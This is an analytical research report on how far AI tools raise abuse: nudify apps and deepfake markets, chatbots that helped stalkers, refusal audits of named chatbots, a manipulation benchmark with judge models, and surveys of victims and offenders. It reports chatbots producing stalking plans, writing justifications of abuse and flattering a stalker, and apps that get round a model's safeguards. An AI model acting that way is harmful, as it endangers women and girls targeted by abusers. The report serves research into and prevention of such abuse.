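An open image generator can produce images of people but not of a particular classmate, so users adapt it with photographs of the person they want to depict. They often share the adapted models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of real people, which had been downloaded just under 15 million times in total.

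Shared models adapted to make sexual images of specific people are of little use to a pupil who wants to target a classmate. Cui and colleagues examined the models that users of one message board shared, and 98.6% depicted female celebrities. Nobody has made a model of the classmate, and the pupil would need about 20 photographs and some technical confidence to make one. A tool that works immediately from a single photograph removes both requirements, making a private person as easy to target as a film star. Counting only adapted models would therefore make it look as if almost all victims were celebrities.

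Cui and colleagues argue that targets have shifted towards private individuals, who made up 55.8% of the people in the fakes they collected, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Easier tools may well have contributed, but this comparison is poor evidence for it because the main site in the earlier research allowed only fakes of celebrities. Comparing the videos and still images in their own data is more useful. Private individuals appeared in 60% of the videos, which usually start from one photograph, and in 53% of the still images, some of which came from adapted models. This difference would be expected if single-photograph tools widen the choice of victim, but it is small, and the software that identified celebrities was right only 88% of the time.

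An average refusal rate across tools can hide how easy abuse is with the most permissive one. If nine tools always refuse and a tenth always complies, the average refusal rate is 90%, but anyone who knows about the tenth tool faces no refusals. In Daffalla and colleagues' audit, 27% of the apps refused to make a fake nude of the light-skinned woman. If a person tried three of the apps at random, all three would refuse only about 2% of the time.

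Averages across models have a further problem, since the safeguards may belong to the app and not to the model underneath. The mainstream assistant that people had used to make sexualised pictures in January 2026 refused the Tech Transparency Project's requests in April, but another company's app that ran on the same developer's technology complied. (Its maker said that it had not known and has since tightened the settings.)

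The best single measure of the barrier is the effort required by the easiest tool a person is likely to know about. That effort can differ a good deal between two pupils in the same school. One may get a link to an easy tool from a friend, while the other tries a well-guarded assistant, gets a refusal and gives up.

### What the price of a commissioned fake shows

People still ask others to make fakes for them. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests on the message board in 41 days, and three quarters were for pictures of private individuals. They could match only 22.6% to a reply, though their face-matching software probably missed some. At that rate, a person would need to post four or five requests on average to get one picture.

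Some people still post requests for others to make these images, even though a website can do it in minutes. They may not know about the websites, may be unable to pay or may want something the websites do badly. ISD's reading of similar posts suggests that some men post because they want to humiliate the woman in front of an audience. The requests therefore do not prove that the people who post them lack skill.

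The price of a commissioned picture is potentially a better measure. Someone has a reason to pay for one when

*price + cost of asking < cost of making it himself*

Asking someone else to make a synthetic image involves delay and the risk of exposure, while making one yourself involves learning what to do, paying for a tool and dealing with refusals. If safeguards hold, most people will find it hard to make the images themselves, and a seller who can get round the safeguards can charge for doing so. If safeguards fail, customers can make their own images, and the price should fall to little more than the cost of the seller's time and computing.

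In the second quarter of 2023, Hughes and colleagues found a seller advertising fake pictures for a dollar each. They took the existence of such sellers as a sign that safeguards were creating some skill barrier. Anyone who bought a picture presumably thought that the money and effort needed to make it themselves were worth more than a dollar. But the listing also shows how low the barrier already was for someone who knew about the seller and was willing to ask, although it doesn't show that anyone bought a picture.

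A low price also doesn't mean that customers could do the work themselves. A haircut is cheap in a town with many barbers, but most people there still can't cut their own hair. In the extreme case of the message board, the most active makers of fakes fulfil public requests for free, partly for recognition and partly to attract customers for private commissions. Many of the people asking may still be unable to make the pictures themselves.

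One of the websites in Gibson and colleagues' study used human experts and charged $20 a picture, about 65 times the average for automated sites. If it had customers, they either wanted something the automated sites did not provide or did not know about them. Face-swap apps without safeguards, however, cost barely more than those with them. Among the apps that Daffalla and colleagues had to pay for, access cost an average of $5.47 for those that made every fake requested and $5.30 for those that refused them all. Apps without safeguards may be too common to charge more, or most customers may only want harmless images, such as friends' faces on film posters.

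The available figures don't establish ISD's claim that competition has pushed prices down significantly. ISD gives a range of 10 to 50 cents a picture for 2026, and Gibson and colleagues' average of 31 cents from 2024 falls in the middle of it. The dollar listing from 2023 doesn't establish a drop either, because a forum seller's price is not comparable with a website's.

To measure the trend properly, researchers would need to track the price of the same kind of picture from the same kind of seller every month. Suppose the price of a commissioned fake rose from $1 to $5 just after the main AI companies tightened their safeguards. The safeguards might have sent more customers to the sellers, or sellers might have left the market for fear of prosecution. The second explanation is plausible in the UK, where making or requesting such an image became an offence in February 2026. Sales figures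 would help to distinguish the two, since the number of sales should rise with the price if there are more customers and fall if there are fewer sellers. Researchers would also need to adjust for quality, because a dollar buys a much better fake now than it did in 2023.

Even perfect data on prices over time would cover only people who pay someone else to make the fakes. If every customer learned to use a free tool, the trade would disappear and the price data would make prevention look successful, even though the number of fakes might be higher than ever.

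### Why traffic and downloads are not offences

Download totals are the largest numbers in this field and the least useful for counting abuse. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women, and put their combined downloads at 705 million. Many were general apps for making videos or swapping faces, and one app for trying on clothes had more than ten million downloads. The apps had earned $117 million, or about 17 cents per download, so most users probably never paid for anything. The download total measures how many people had a capable tool on their phones, and is of little use even as an upper limit on abuse.

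Visits to dedicated websites are closer to the behaviour of interest. The 181 sites in ISD's study all offered to make sexual images from an uploaded photograph, and together they had 40.1 million unique visitors a month. However, that figure is a commercial company's estimate, and a person who visits three of the sites is counted three times. Visitors also include journalists, worried parents and people who look but don't make an image, and news coverage attracts more of them. Puglielli and Craanen (2025), in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, found that Google searches for one tool jumped after a British MP called for a ban on it.

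If the 40.1 million are 20 million different people and 1% of them make a fake of someone they know, there are 200,000 offenders a month. If 10% do, there are two million. None of the audits measured that share. Some of those offenders would also have used the 2020 bot or asked a stranger, so the marginal uplift would be smaller than the number of offenders. The 40.1 million figure also leaves out phone apps, bots on messaging services and software that runs on the user's own computer, and including them would raise the estimates.

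The counts do not form a trend either, because each team chose its sites differently. ISD cites an investigation that found 24 million monthly visitors to 34 providers in 2023, and Puglielli and Craanen recorded 20.7 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025. The 40.1 million figure covers 181 sites, which will normally have more visitors than 31.

Requests on the message board are better evidence of attempts, since each is for a fake of a particular person. Cui and colleagues counted 12,615 requests for pictures of private individuals, about 300 a day on a single board. They describe the targets as people in the requesters' own social circles, which is probably true of many, but their definition of a private individual includes any stranger with fewer than 10,000 followers. ISD searched almost 110,000 posts from more than 30 platforms and found only 45 that referred to "my girlfriend" as the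 target and 30 to "my ex", though most people who post have no reason to mention the relationship.

Request counts also don't show how many people are asking. Three hundred requests a day could come from a few dozen habitual users or from hundreds of people who each ask once. The posts don't show how many others had the same motive and did nothing either, and the attempt rate depends on that number.

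## Help with stalking, harassment and impersonation

Tests of chatbots can measure what help is available to a stalker, but they reveal less about how much abuse follows than tests of image tools do. A stalker may ignore a chatbot's advice, misunderstand it or act on it weeks later, whereas a nudify tool produces a picture that researchers can inspect.

### Four roles for a chatbot

McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, divide the part that chatbots play in violence against women and girls into four types:

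- **Chatbot-driven abuse** starts with the chatbot, as when an AI companion sends its user unwanted sexual messages.
- **Chatbot-enabled abuse** is abuse that a user commits with advice, tools or encouragement from a chatbot.
- **Chatbot-simulated abuse** is role play in which the user and the chatbot act out rape, incest or other abuse.
- **Chatbot-normalising abuse** occurs when a chatbot excuses or trivialises violence, for example by agreeing with a myth about rape.

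The types overlap, but only chatbot-enabled abuse necessarily involves an offender using the chatbot against someone else, so it matters most here.

McGlynn and colleagues also reviewed the research, finding 2,345 potentially relevant studies and keeping 16: 12 academic studies and four reports by organisations such as UNESCO. Most of the others dealt with different subjects, such as bias in AI or people's rudeness to voice assistants. Of the 12 academic studies, only five had been peer reviewed, six concerned a single companion app, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier. Just one described its subject as violence against women. McGlynn and colleagues attribute this to "epistemic invisibility", meaning that researchers do not recognise the abuse as a subject. That may be right, but the small number of studies does not show how common the abuse is, because there would be few studies whether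 it was rare or overlooked.

McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 15 experts but no victims, because five months was too short to interview victims safely. Their chapter on stalking relies mostly on other material, including journalists' tests of the chatbot Grok, ten cases collected by the news site Futurism, a Rolling Stone article about a convicted stalker, a 2023 UNESCO test, and tests by Refuge, a British charity that supports victims of domestic abuse.

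In these tests, some chatbots gave investigators detailed help when asked. McGlynn and colleagues call chatbot-enabled abuse "markedly more dangerous" than earlier abuse through technology, because the advice is so detailed and personal. They infer this from the chatbots' answers, and none of the tests compared stalkers who had a chatbot with stalkers who had only a search engine.

"Enabled" also covers several kinds of help. A chatbot can find information about a person, make a plan, write many messages, imitate someone, or encourage the user. These differ in how much they add to what the user could do without AI.

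### Finding a person and making a plan

In one of the journalists' tests, Grok produced a plan for stalking a university classmate and made it more specific as it drew on public information about the classmate's life. A determined person could have gathered the same information with a search engine. McGlynn and colleagues concede that advice on grooming children is also available through ordinary searches, but they point out that a chatbot supplies it faster and fits it to the user's questions.

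The chatbot therefore mainly saves time. This matters little to a former partner who still knows where the woman works and who her friends are, but more to one who has lost track of her, or to someone who has met a woman once and knows only her first name. The several evenings a search used to take may have deterred such people. The harmless trial proposed earlier, in which volunteers look for an invented person's favourite café, would measure both the time saved and how often the AI was wrong. Errors matter because a false address does not help the stalker and may endanger whoever lives there.

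Chatbots differ more from search engines when they help with planning. A search engine returns results for the question the user thought of, but in Refuge's tests, chatbots also made suggestions that staff had not asked for. This resembles the onboarding uplift in the hacking trial, because a man who has never monitored anyone may not know what to search for, and a chatbot can suggest the next step. Forums for suspicious partners also suggested next steps, but more slowly.

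### Messages in volume

Harassing someone on a large scale takes very little skill. KIRO 7's *Man sentenced to 80 months in cyberstalking case made 600 harassing calls* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the man called his victim about 600 times in one week. Long harassment campaigns also predate today's chatbots. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Sentenced for Extensive Cyberstalking and Threats Campaign* describes an 18-month campaign against a former schoolmate by a man whom police arrested in August 2018.

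People who work against online abuse nevertheless expect AI to increase its volume. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held five workshops with 43 experts between March 2024 and January 2025, one each on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Experts in every workshop expected AI to let people produce harmful material faster and with less skill. In the harassment workshop, one expert said that a lone person could now do what had once taken a large operation, and that the targets now included teachers and pupils as well as celebrities.

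These are informed opinions, useful for deciding what to measure. But each field had only one group of eight to ten people, and most of the researchers worked for Google, which hosted the workshops. The organisers also asked the experts how attackers might use AI, which could have led them to dwell on threats. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that the format may have influenced what people said.

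Their clearest example of greater volume is scams, where one person can oversee chatbots that write to many victims at once. Each extra victim is worth money to a scammer. A stalker usually has one victim, who can read only so many messages and may block him after the first few, so being able to write thousands helps him much less.

Automation could matter more by making harassment last longer. A man who has to write every message may calm down or get bored, but an agent he set up in the first week could keep sending messages after he lost interest. This would add to the harassment without adding offenders or victims, so researchers would miss it if they surveyed only how many people had been harassed and didn't ask how long it lasted.

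### Imitating a person

The best-documented case of impersonation with chatbots involves a skilled offender. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), James Florence, a Massachusetts man, admits making at least three chatbots on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024. They used a woman's name, picture and personal details. If a stranger asked one where she lived, it could give her real address and invite the stranger over. Florence agreed to plead guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material, and received nine years in prison. The chatbots were part of the cyberstalking, not a separate offence.

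But Florence had been impersonating women for more than a decade by then. According to the same document, by 2011 he had made a fake Facebook account in one victim's name, and that September he had pictures of another victim's face on other women's bodies. In 2017 he posted an advertisement for casual sex that appeared to be from the woman he later based a chatbot on. He had also worked for software companies. The U.S. Department of Justice counts more than 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms over 16 years.

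The chatbots could converse with any number of strangers at any hour, whereas a stranger who answered one of the older fake profiles had to wait for Florence to write back. This may well have made the harassment worse, but the baseline was already severe because false advertisements could bring strangers to a victim's door long before chatbots could.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign* describes Florence's chatbots as imitating conversation by text or voice. AI probably adds most to a low-skill offender's abilities by imitating voices. The former partner knows the woman's nicknames and turns of phrase, so he can write a passable message in her style without help. Hardly anyone can reproduce another person's voice, and a search engine cannot do it for them. But a convincing voice is useful only if he has somebody to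 deceive with it, such as a bank or a relative, and he may already have her passwords, which could make some of that deception unnecessary.

### Encouragement

In another prosecution, the chatbot allegedly helped in a way that had little to do with skill. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025) announced a 14-count indictment of Brett Dadig, a podcaster from near Pittsburgh. The indictment alleged that he relied on a chatbot's advice when he tried to meet women at gyms, and that he then harassed and threatened them. The department's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026) reported that he admitted 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats, involving 11 women. WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women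 online* (2026) reported his prison sentence in October.

Dadig turned up at women's homes and workplaces, called them, posted their pictures and talked about them on his podcast. None of this required technical help. Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* reports allegations that he used ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend", and that it encouraged him to continue the podcast and visit more gyms.

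Dadig himself claims that ChatGPT encouraged him, as Ward makes clear in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*. Blaming a chatbot would be a convenient new way to deny responsibility. Transcripts could show what ChatGPT wrote to him, but not whether he would have stopped if it had responded differently.

Even so, there are good reasons to think that encouragement matters more than skill for offenders like him. The simplified decision rule from the discussion of opportunity helps explain why. Suppose that for the former partner the reward is 10, effort is 1, skill is 0, expected punishment is 4 and guilt is 6. The last four add up to 11, which is more than the reward, so he leaves the woman alone. A chatbot that did all the work for him would lower the total only to 10, which equals the reward, so he still wouldn't act. But if it persuades him that she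 has wronged him and deserves what she gets, and his guilt falls from 6 to 3, the total drops to 8 and he goes ahead. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that asks him how she might feel could raise his guilt and prevent an offence.

Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, tested how readily chatbots justify abuse. In December 2025 they sent 1,600 requests to each of six systems. Every request asked for a short first-person text defending digital abuse of a woman, such as tracking her location or threatening to expose her secrets. The results fell into two groups:

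| System | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% |

The four lenient systems were capable of refusing. When the researchers put a notice mentioning a European law on violence against women before each request, all six systems refused nearly everything.

The two strict systems, ChatGPT and Claude, were more lenient when the man and woman were a couple. In 300 matched pairs of requests that differed only in how the man described the woman, ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when she was his partner as when she was a stranger or slight acquaintance, and Claude complied 10.8 times as often. The researchers deliberately oversampled situations in which the systems had complied before, so these ratios do not describe requests in general. In the full set,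 ChatGPT complied with 15.3% of requests about a wife or live-in partner, 19.1% about a long-term partner and 3.4% about a stranger. By subtraction, it complied with about 3.3% of those about a former partner or someone the man was dating, which suggests that a former partner would have got much less help from ChatGPT than a man still in the relationship.

Lyu and colleagues argue that abusers used to have to think up their own justifications, and that they can now get them from chatbots with almost no effort. Chatbots do make the writing easier, but abusers already had excuses, and criminologists listed the common ones in 1957. The study measured only whether the text was available, not whether anyone would believe it or act on it. Because the requests were for messages to the woman, the results are better evidence about help with pressuring her than about how a man persuades himself.

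Evidence on self-persuasion has to come from studying people. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in the journal Science, which found that AI that flatters its users makes them less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on it. If that effect extends to people with a serious grievance, a chatbot could increase abuse without teaching them anything. Futurism's ten cases fit this, because ChatGPT allegedly encouraged users' fixations on real people. But someone with a fixation may keep pursuing a person with or without approval, so encouragement may make more difference to people who are still undecided.

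Friends and forums can also encourage abuse. But a friend may get tired of hearing the former partner talk about the woman, take her side or warn her, while a chatbot is available at any hour and usually has only his version of events. The chatbot's influence should therefore be compared with that of the people he would otherwise have talked to, some of whom would have encouraged him.

### Why a case cannot show uplift

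Cases like these prove that an offender can use a chatbot while committing abuse, but not that the chatbot caused abuse that would not otherwise have happened. Courts seldom need to decide whether it did. McGlynn and colleagues explain that in England and Wales a person can be guilty of assisting a crime even if the offender would have committed it anyway. In Dadig's case, the prosecution had to prove stalking and threats, but not what had led to them.

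The number of such cases will also rise as more people use chatbots, even if chatbots have no effect on abuse. Lyu and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had reached about 10% of the world's adults by July 2025. If stalkers used it at the same rate, 1,000 out of every 10,000 would have been users, and some of them would have asked it about their victims. If that rate doubled, the number asking about their victims would double too, even if the number of stalkers stayed the same.

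Investigators can also detect a chatbot's influence more easily than other influences, such as a friend's spoken encouragement, because chatbots leave a written record. News outlets are more likely to report a stalking case when it involves ChatGPT. But most stalkers never appear in court, and those who do may be the less careful ones, so prosecutions could also understate how many offenders get useful help.

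The written record of a chat can make abuse riskier for the offender. *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026) reports that OpenAI alerted the FBI to a Florida man who had used ChatGPT to plan violence against his former girlfriend, and that a court gave him eight years' probation. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) covers his guilty plea. These are news reports, not court records, so they are weak evidence of exactly what he admitted. But if potential offenders learn that a company may report them, the punishment they expect goes up, which could offset some of the help they get from AI. The deterrent would be much weaker for a model running on the offender's own computer.

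To estimate uplift, researchers would need to know about the people who asked for help and then did nothing, as well as those who went on to offend. AI companies are best placed to count the requests. In *AI's Next Safety Test*, D'Rosario (2025) calls on them to publish how often users ask about coercive control and domestic violence and how their systems respond. His main concern is victims' safety, but the same figures would help show how common prosecuted cases are among all users who raise the subject.

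### Requests that look innocent

A refusal test sends a chatbot harmful requests and counts how many it turns down. This works reasonably well for requests that are harmful whoever makes them, but badly for stalking, because many of the requests would be harmless from almost anyone else. For example, a man might ask for help with an affectionate birthday message to his former wife. Whether the message is kind or frightening depends on whether she has a court order against him, which he has no reason to mention.

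Lyu and colleagues included the woman's reaction to the man in their requests. Claude complied with 29 of 400 requests in which she only seemed uncomfortable, but with one of 400 in which she had taken defensive action such as blocking him or consulting a lawyer. A real user would probably not mention the blocking or the lawyer. The two strict systems' high refusal rates therefore probably overstate how often they would refuse a real abuser.

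Tan and colleagues built a test that includes less obvious requests. Half of its 110 requests come from people who want to manipulate someone, and half from people who may be victims. One manipulator asks, "The other person is pulling away. How do I regain control of the conversation?" The researchers ran a small open model on a local computer as an agent, with simulated tools and no internet access, and used a second model to judge its answers. The second model flagged harmful help in 38 of the 55 answers to manipulators (69%) and in one of the 55 answers to possible victims. A general instruction to be safe reduced the rate for manipulators only to 60%.

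A second judge model gave a figure of 36.4%. The paper labels this as covering only the manipulators' requests, but the percentages next to it correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 110, not 55. The figure therefore probably covers the whole test. If so, it is close to the first judge's figure of 35.5% for the whole test.

People found it harder to judge whether the model had given harmful help than whether it had refused. When three annotators labelled 60 of the answers, their agreement was 0.49 on harmful help and 0.90 on refusal, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people who can see both the request and the answer disagree this much, an automatic filter will make many mistakes too. The results come from one small model, and no agent contacted a real person, so 69% is not an estimate of how often agents in general would help an abuser.

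Tan and colleagues also tried a filter designed for relationship abuse, which removed every answer that the judge considered harmful. The design partly guaranteed this result, because the filter used the same judge's scores to decide what to block. The filter was also given information about which requests came from manipulators. Without that information, it still blocked the harmful answers, but it also blocked one to a possible victim, who had asked whether something a chat partner said was manipulative.

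Such mistakes would be common in ordinary use, where few requests come from abusers. Suppose that 100,000 people ask for help with a message to a former partner and 100 of them are stalkers. A filter that catches 90% of the stalkers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 90 stalkers and 4,995 other people, so about 98% of the people it flags will not be stalkers. A company could reduce the errors by letting its chatbot remember earlier conversations, in which the man may have mentioned the court order. But a detailed memory of someone's relationships also endangers victims. D'Rosario warns that if a woman asks a chatbot how to leave safely, her partner may be able to read the saved conversation.

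## What surveys of victims and offenders show

Audits and chatbot tests show what people could do with AI, but researchers need surveys to estimate how many have done it. Surveys can reach victims who never went to the police and offenders who were never caught, but they rely on people admitting to something shameful or criminal. Because few people have made a sexual deepfake, a small number of careless answers can badly distort the estimate.

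### What adults report

The earliest large survey of sexual deepfakes took place online in May and June 2023 and is reported in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025). More than 16,000 adults in ten countries responded, and the researchers aimed to match each country's population by age, gender and region. Of the respondents, 2.2% said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of them, a figure also cited in Döring and Le's (2026) research overview. In the same survey, 1.8% said they had done one of these things to someone else.

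Both figures leave out a good deal because they cover only deepfake videos. The researchers first asked about digitally altered sexual images of any kind, then asked people who had experience of them whether the material included a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. Someone who had used a nudify tool to make only still pictures did not count.

Rebecca Umbach of Google also led a survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* that the researchers recruited about 2,400 people in each country from the online panels of Sago, a market research company. One question was how many times since turning 18 the respondent had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual image" of another adult without permission. Overall, 3.2% had made, shared or threatened to share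 a sexual deepfake, with rates of 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US.

All respondents in both surveys were adults and answered only about what had happened since they turned 18, so neither survey covers pupils who target classmates.

### What young people report

The American child-protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Thred's *Study reveals explicit deepfakes are rife among US teens* dates the survey to October 2024. Six per cent of respondents said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 2%, or only 24 people, said they had made one of somebody else.

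Three months later, a survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 produced far higher figures. Steel (2026) found in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* that 36.3% said someone had made a naked AI image of them without their consent, and 33.2% said someone had shared one. Steel reports that 55.3% had made at least one image with a nudify tool, but this figure includes pictures that teenagers made of themselves, the most common type, so it does not measure the rate of abuse.

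More recently, Thorn surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 online in November and December 2025 for its annual *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026) reports that 4% of the teenagers said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Another 7% had seen one of another young person, and 13% did not know whether they had.

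UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) draws on household surveys in 11 countries, which can include children who would never join an online panel. One child aged 12 to 17 and one parent or caregiver took part from each household. UNICEF estimates that in the past year people turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children in these countries into sexual deepfakes. In some of the countries, this happened to 1 child in 25.

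Cubitt, Logos and colleagues surveyed Australians aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026 for *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (2026). They asked whether, before respondents turned 18, anyone had shared a sexual image of them without consent or an adult had made sexual requests of them online, and whether AI was involved. According to *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a statement by Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney, AI was involved in about a quarter of the image cases, and at least 1 in 25 of the 1,894 respondents had experienced abuse involving AI or had a close friend who had.

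### Why the figures do not form a trend

The surveys measured different things, so differences between their results are not reliable evidence of change over time. Offending by adults appears to have risen from 1.8% in 2023 to 3.2% in the later survey. Among American teenagers, the share who had ever been victims appears to have risen from 6% to 36% and then fallen to 4% in little more than a year. That fall can't be real, because anyone who has ever been a victim still counts as one a year later.

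| Survey | Fieldwork or publication | Respondents | What counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries | May–June 2023 | Adults | Deepfake videos | Since age 18 | 2.2% victims, 1.8% offenders |
| Three countries | Published 2026 | Adults | AI images and videos | Since age 18 | 3.2% offenders |
| Thorn | October 2024 | Ages 13–20 | Deepfake nudes | Ever | 6% victims, 2% offenders |
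| Steel | January 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Naked AI images | Ever | 36.3% victims |
| Thorn | November–December 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Deepfake nudes | Ever | 4% victims |
| UNICEF | Published 2026 | Ages 12–17 | Sexual deepfakes | Past year | 4% victims in some countries |
| Cubitt and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Ages 16–18 | AI in image sharing or adults' requests | Before age 18 | 4% victims or close friends of victims |

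Much of the apparent rise among adults comes from the choice of countries. The US was in both surveys, and its rate of offending was 2.6% each time. Australia's went up from 2.4% to 3.5%, but the later survey also counted still pictures, which could account for the increase. The UK, with by far the highest rate, was only in the later survey. There is no obvious reason why British adults should offend more than twice as often as Americans, so differences between the panels may be partly responsible. (The simple average of the three countries is 4.1%, so the researchers evidently weighted the 3.2% by population, which gives the US most of the influence.)

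Estimates also depend on who is asked. In the three-country survey, 18% of adults had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes. In 2023 the figure was 6.2% for fakes of celebrities and 2.9% for fakes of ordinary people, but the researchers asked only the 28% of respondents who already knew something about the subject and counted everyone else as not having viewed any.

Lifetime and yearly figures are not comparable either. If 0.5% of adults make their first deepfake each year, the share who have ever made one will rise from 2% to 3% in two years, even though the number of new offenders each year hasn't changed. UNICEF's question about the past year avoids this problem, so it is the better basis for measuring a trend if UNICEF repeats it.

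Some surveys define victims very broadly. Internet Matters, a British charity, found that 13% of UK teenagers had had an "experience" with a nude deepfake. *Teens Now Fear Deepfakes More Than Real Nudes* (Quinn) explains that this included coming across one online or knowing someone who had used a nudify tool. The Australian figure of 1 in 25 (4%) includes young people whose close friends were victims, but *Sword and shield* (Kelly, 2026) gives it as the share who had experienced the abuse themselves. If each teenager knew what had happened to two close friends, and the friends' experiences were unrelated, a direct rate of about 1.4% would be enough to produce the 4% figure.

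Even Thorn's two surveys do not establish a fall. If 700 teenagers had answered each time, a drop from 6% to 4% could still be chance.

Most of these respondents had signed up to answer surveys for rewards, and people who do that may differ from those who don't. Quotas can make a panel match the population by age and gender, but not by how people use the internet or how carefully they answer. In Steel's survey, only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed, and parents whose children had already had trouble with such images may have been more willing. Under the extreme assumption that none of the other children had been victims, the rate among all the children would be about 3.9%, not 36.3%. Researchers can reduce the problem by using panels recruited at random from the population, as *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* did for a less sensitive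 subject.

### How wrong answers can outnumber right ones

Suppose that 1% of adults have made a sexual deepfake, that 70% of them admit it, and that 1.5% of everyone else wrongly says yes. Some of those people click without reading, some misunderstand the question, and some think it would be funny to say yes. In a survey of 10,000 adults, the answers would look like this:

| | Respondents | Answer yes |
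|---|---|---|
| Have offended | 100 | 70 |
| Have not offended | 9,900 | about 149 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 219 |

The survey would put the rate of offending at about 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. About two thirds of the apparent offenders, 149 out of 219, would not have offended. Offenders who lie lower the estimate, but there are only 100 offenders in the sample. Each of the other 9,900 people is less likely to answer wrongly, but there are so many of them that their mistaken yeses outnumber the offenders' false denials.

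Errors like these make change hard to detect. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the survey result would rise only to 2.9%. If the true rate stayed at 1% but the share of non-offenders who answered wrongly rose from 1.5% to 2.5%, the result would be 3.2%, the same as in the three-country survey. Nobody knows the error rates of the actual surveys, but slightly less careful respondents could by themselves produce a rise as large as the one from 1.8% to 3.2%.

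This kind of error alone cannot easily explain a figure as high as the 36.3% in Steel's survey, but some of the survey's other answers look unreliable. Of the 936 young people who agreed to take part, 264 gave an age outside the range of 13 to 17, although their parents had joined the panel with a child of the right age in mind. Steel excluded them, but others may have given a false age within the range. Also, 44% said they had shared a nude of themselves that they had made with a nudify tool. That is hard to believe, because only 13% of the teenagers in Thorn's 2024 survey had shared any sexual image of themselves, real or fake.

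#### Remedies

An attention check tells respondents to choose a particular answer, and people who aren't reading will usually choose a different one. Steel included one, and the survey company Qualtrics also discarded answers from anyone who finished in less than half the usual time. If such checks cut the share of non-offenders who answer wrongly from 1.5% to 0.5%, the result in the example falls to 1.2%, and errors make up about two fifths of the apparent offenders. But a respondent who reads every question and lies as a joke will pass the check. Researchers could catch some of these respondents by asking whether they have used an app that doesn't exist.

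In a list experiment, offenders don't have to admit anything directly. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus one about having made a sexual deepfake. If the first group's average is 2.00 and the second's is 2.02, about 2% of respondents have made one.

This method mainly addresses dishonest denials, which are the smaller problem in the example. It is also very imprecise for rare behaviour. If respondents' totals have a standard deviation of about one, a list experiment with 7,231 respondents would have a margin of error of 4.6 percentage points, which is more than the rate itself. Careless respondents also distort the estimate. Someone who picks a number at random will average 2 on the shorter list and 2.5 on the longer one, so every 1% of respondents who do this adds half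 a percentage point to the estimate.

Follow-up questions look more useful. Researchers can ask everyone who says yes which tool they used, roughly when, and how they knew the person in the picture. People who clicked yes by mistake can correct themselves, and people who made it up may contradict themselves. If the follow-ups remove 80% of the false yes answers and 10% of the true ones, 63 real offenders and about 30 false ones remain. The estimated rate is then 0.9%, close to the true 1%, although a third of the apparent offenders are still false positives.

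False answers can also inflate the counts in surveys of victims, but these surveys miss cases too, because people often don't know that a fake of them exists. Of the 24 young people in Thorn's survey who had made deepfake nudes, 27% said they had never shared them, so their victims are unlikely to have known there was anything to report. Victims may also be unable to tell whether an image is AI-generated, conventionally edited or a real photograph. The false reports and the missing ones may roughly cancel out in some surveys, but there is no reason to expect that in general.

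### Who the offenders are and what they want

In the three-country survey, men and younger adults were more likely to say they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake. Older adults have had more years since turning 18 in which to offend, so younger adults either offend at a much higher rate each year, admit it more readily, or answer less carefully.

People who had made deepfakes most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, while those who had shared them most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. Fewer gave a hostile reason, but 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the reputation of the person depicted. The young people in Thorn's survey mentioned sexual curiosity, pressure from friends and revenge, including revenge for bullying.

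These answers warrant some scepticism, because curiosity about technology sounds better than a wish to humiliate someone. People who abuse others with real images also play down what they did. *Image-based abuse perp motivations*, by researchers working with Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports interviews with 16 adult offenders, who showed little remorse and tended to blame the victim.

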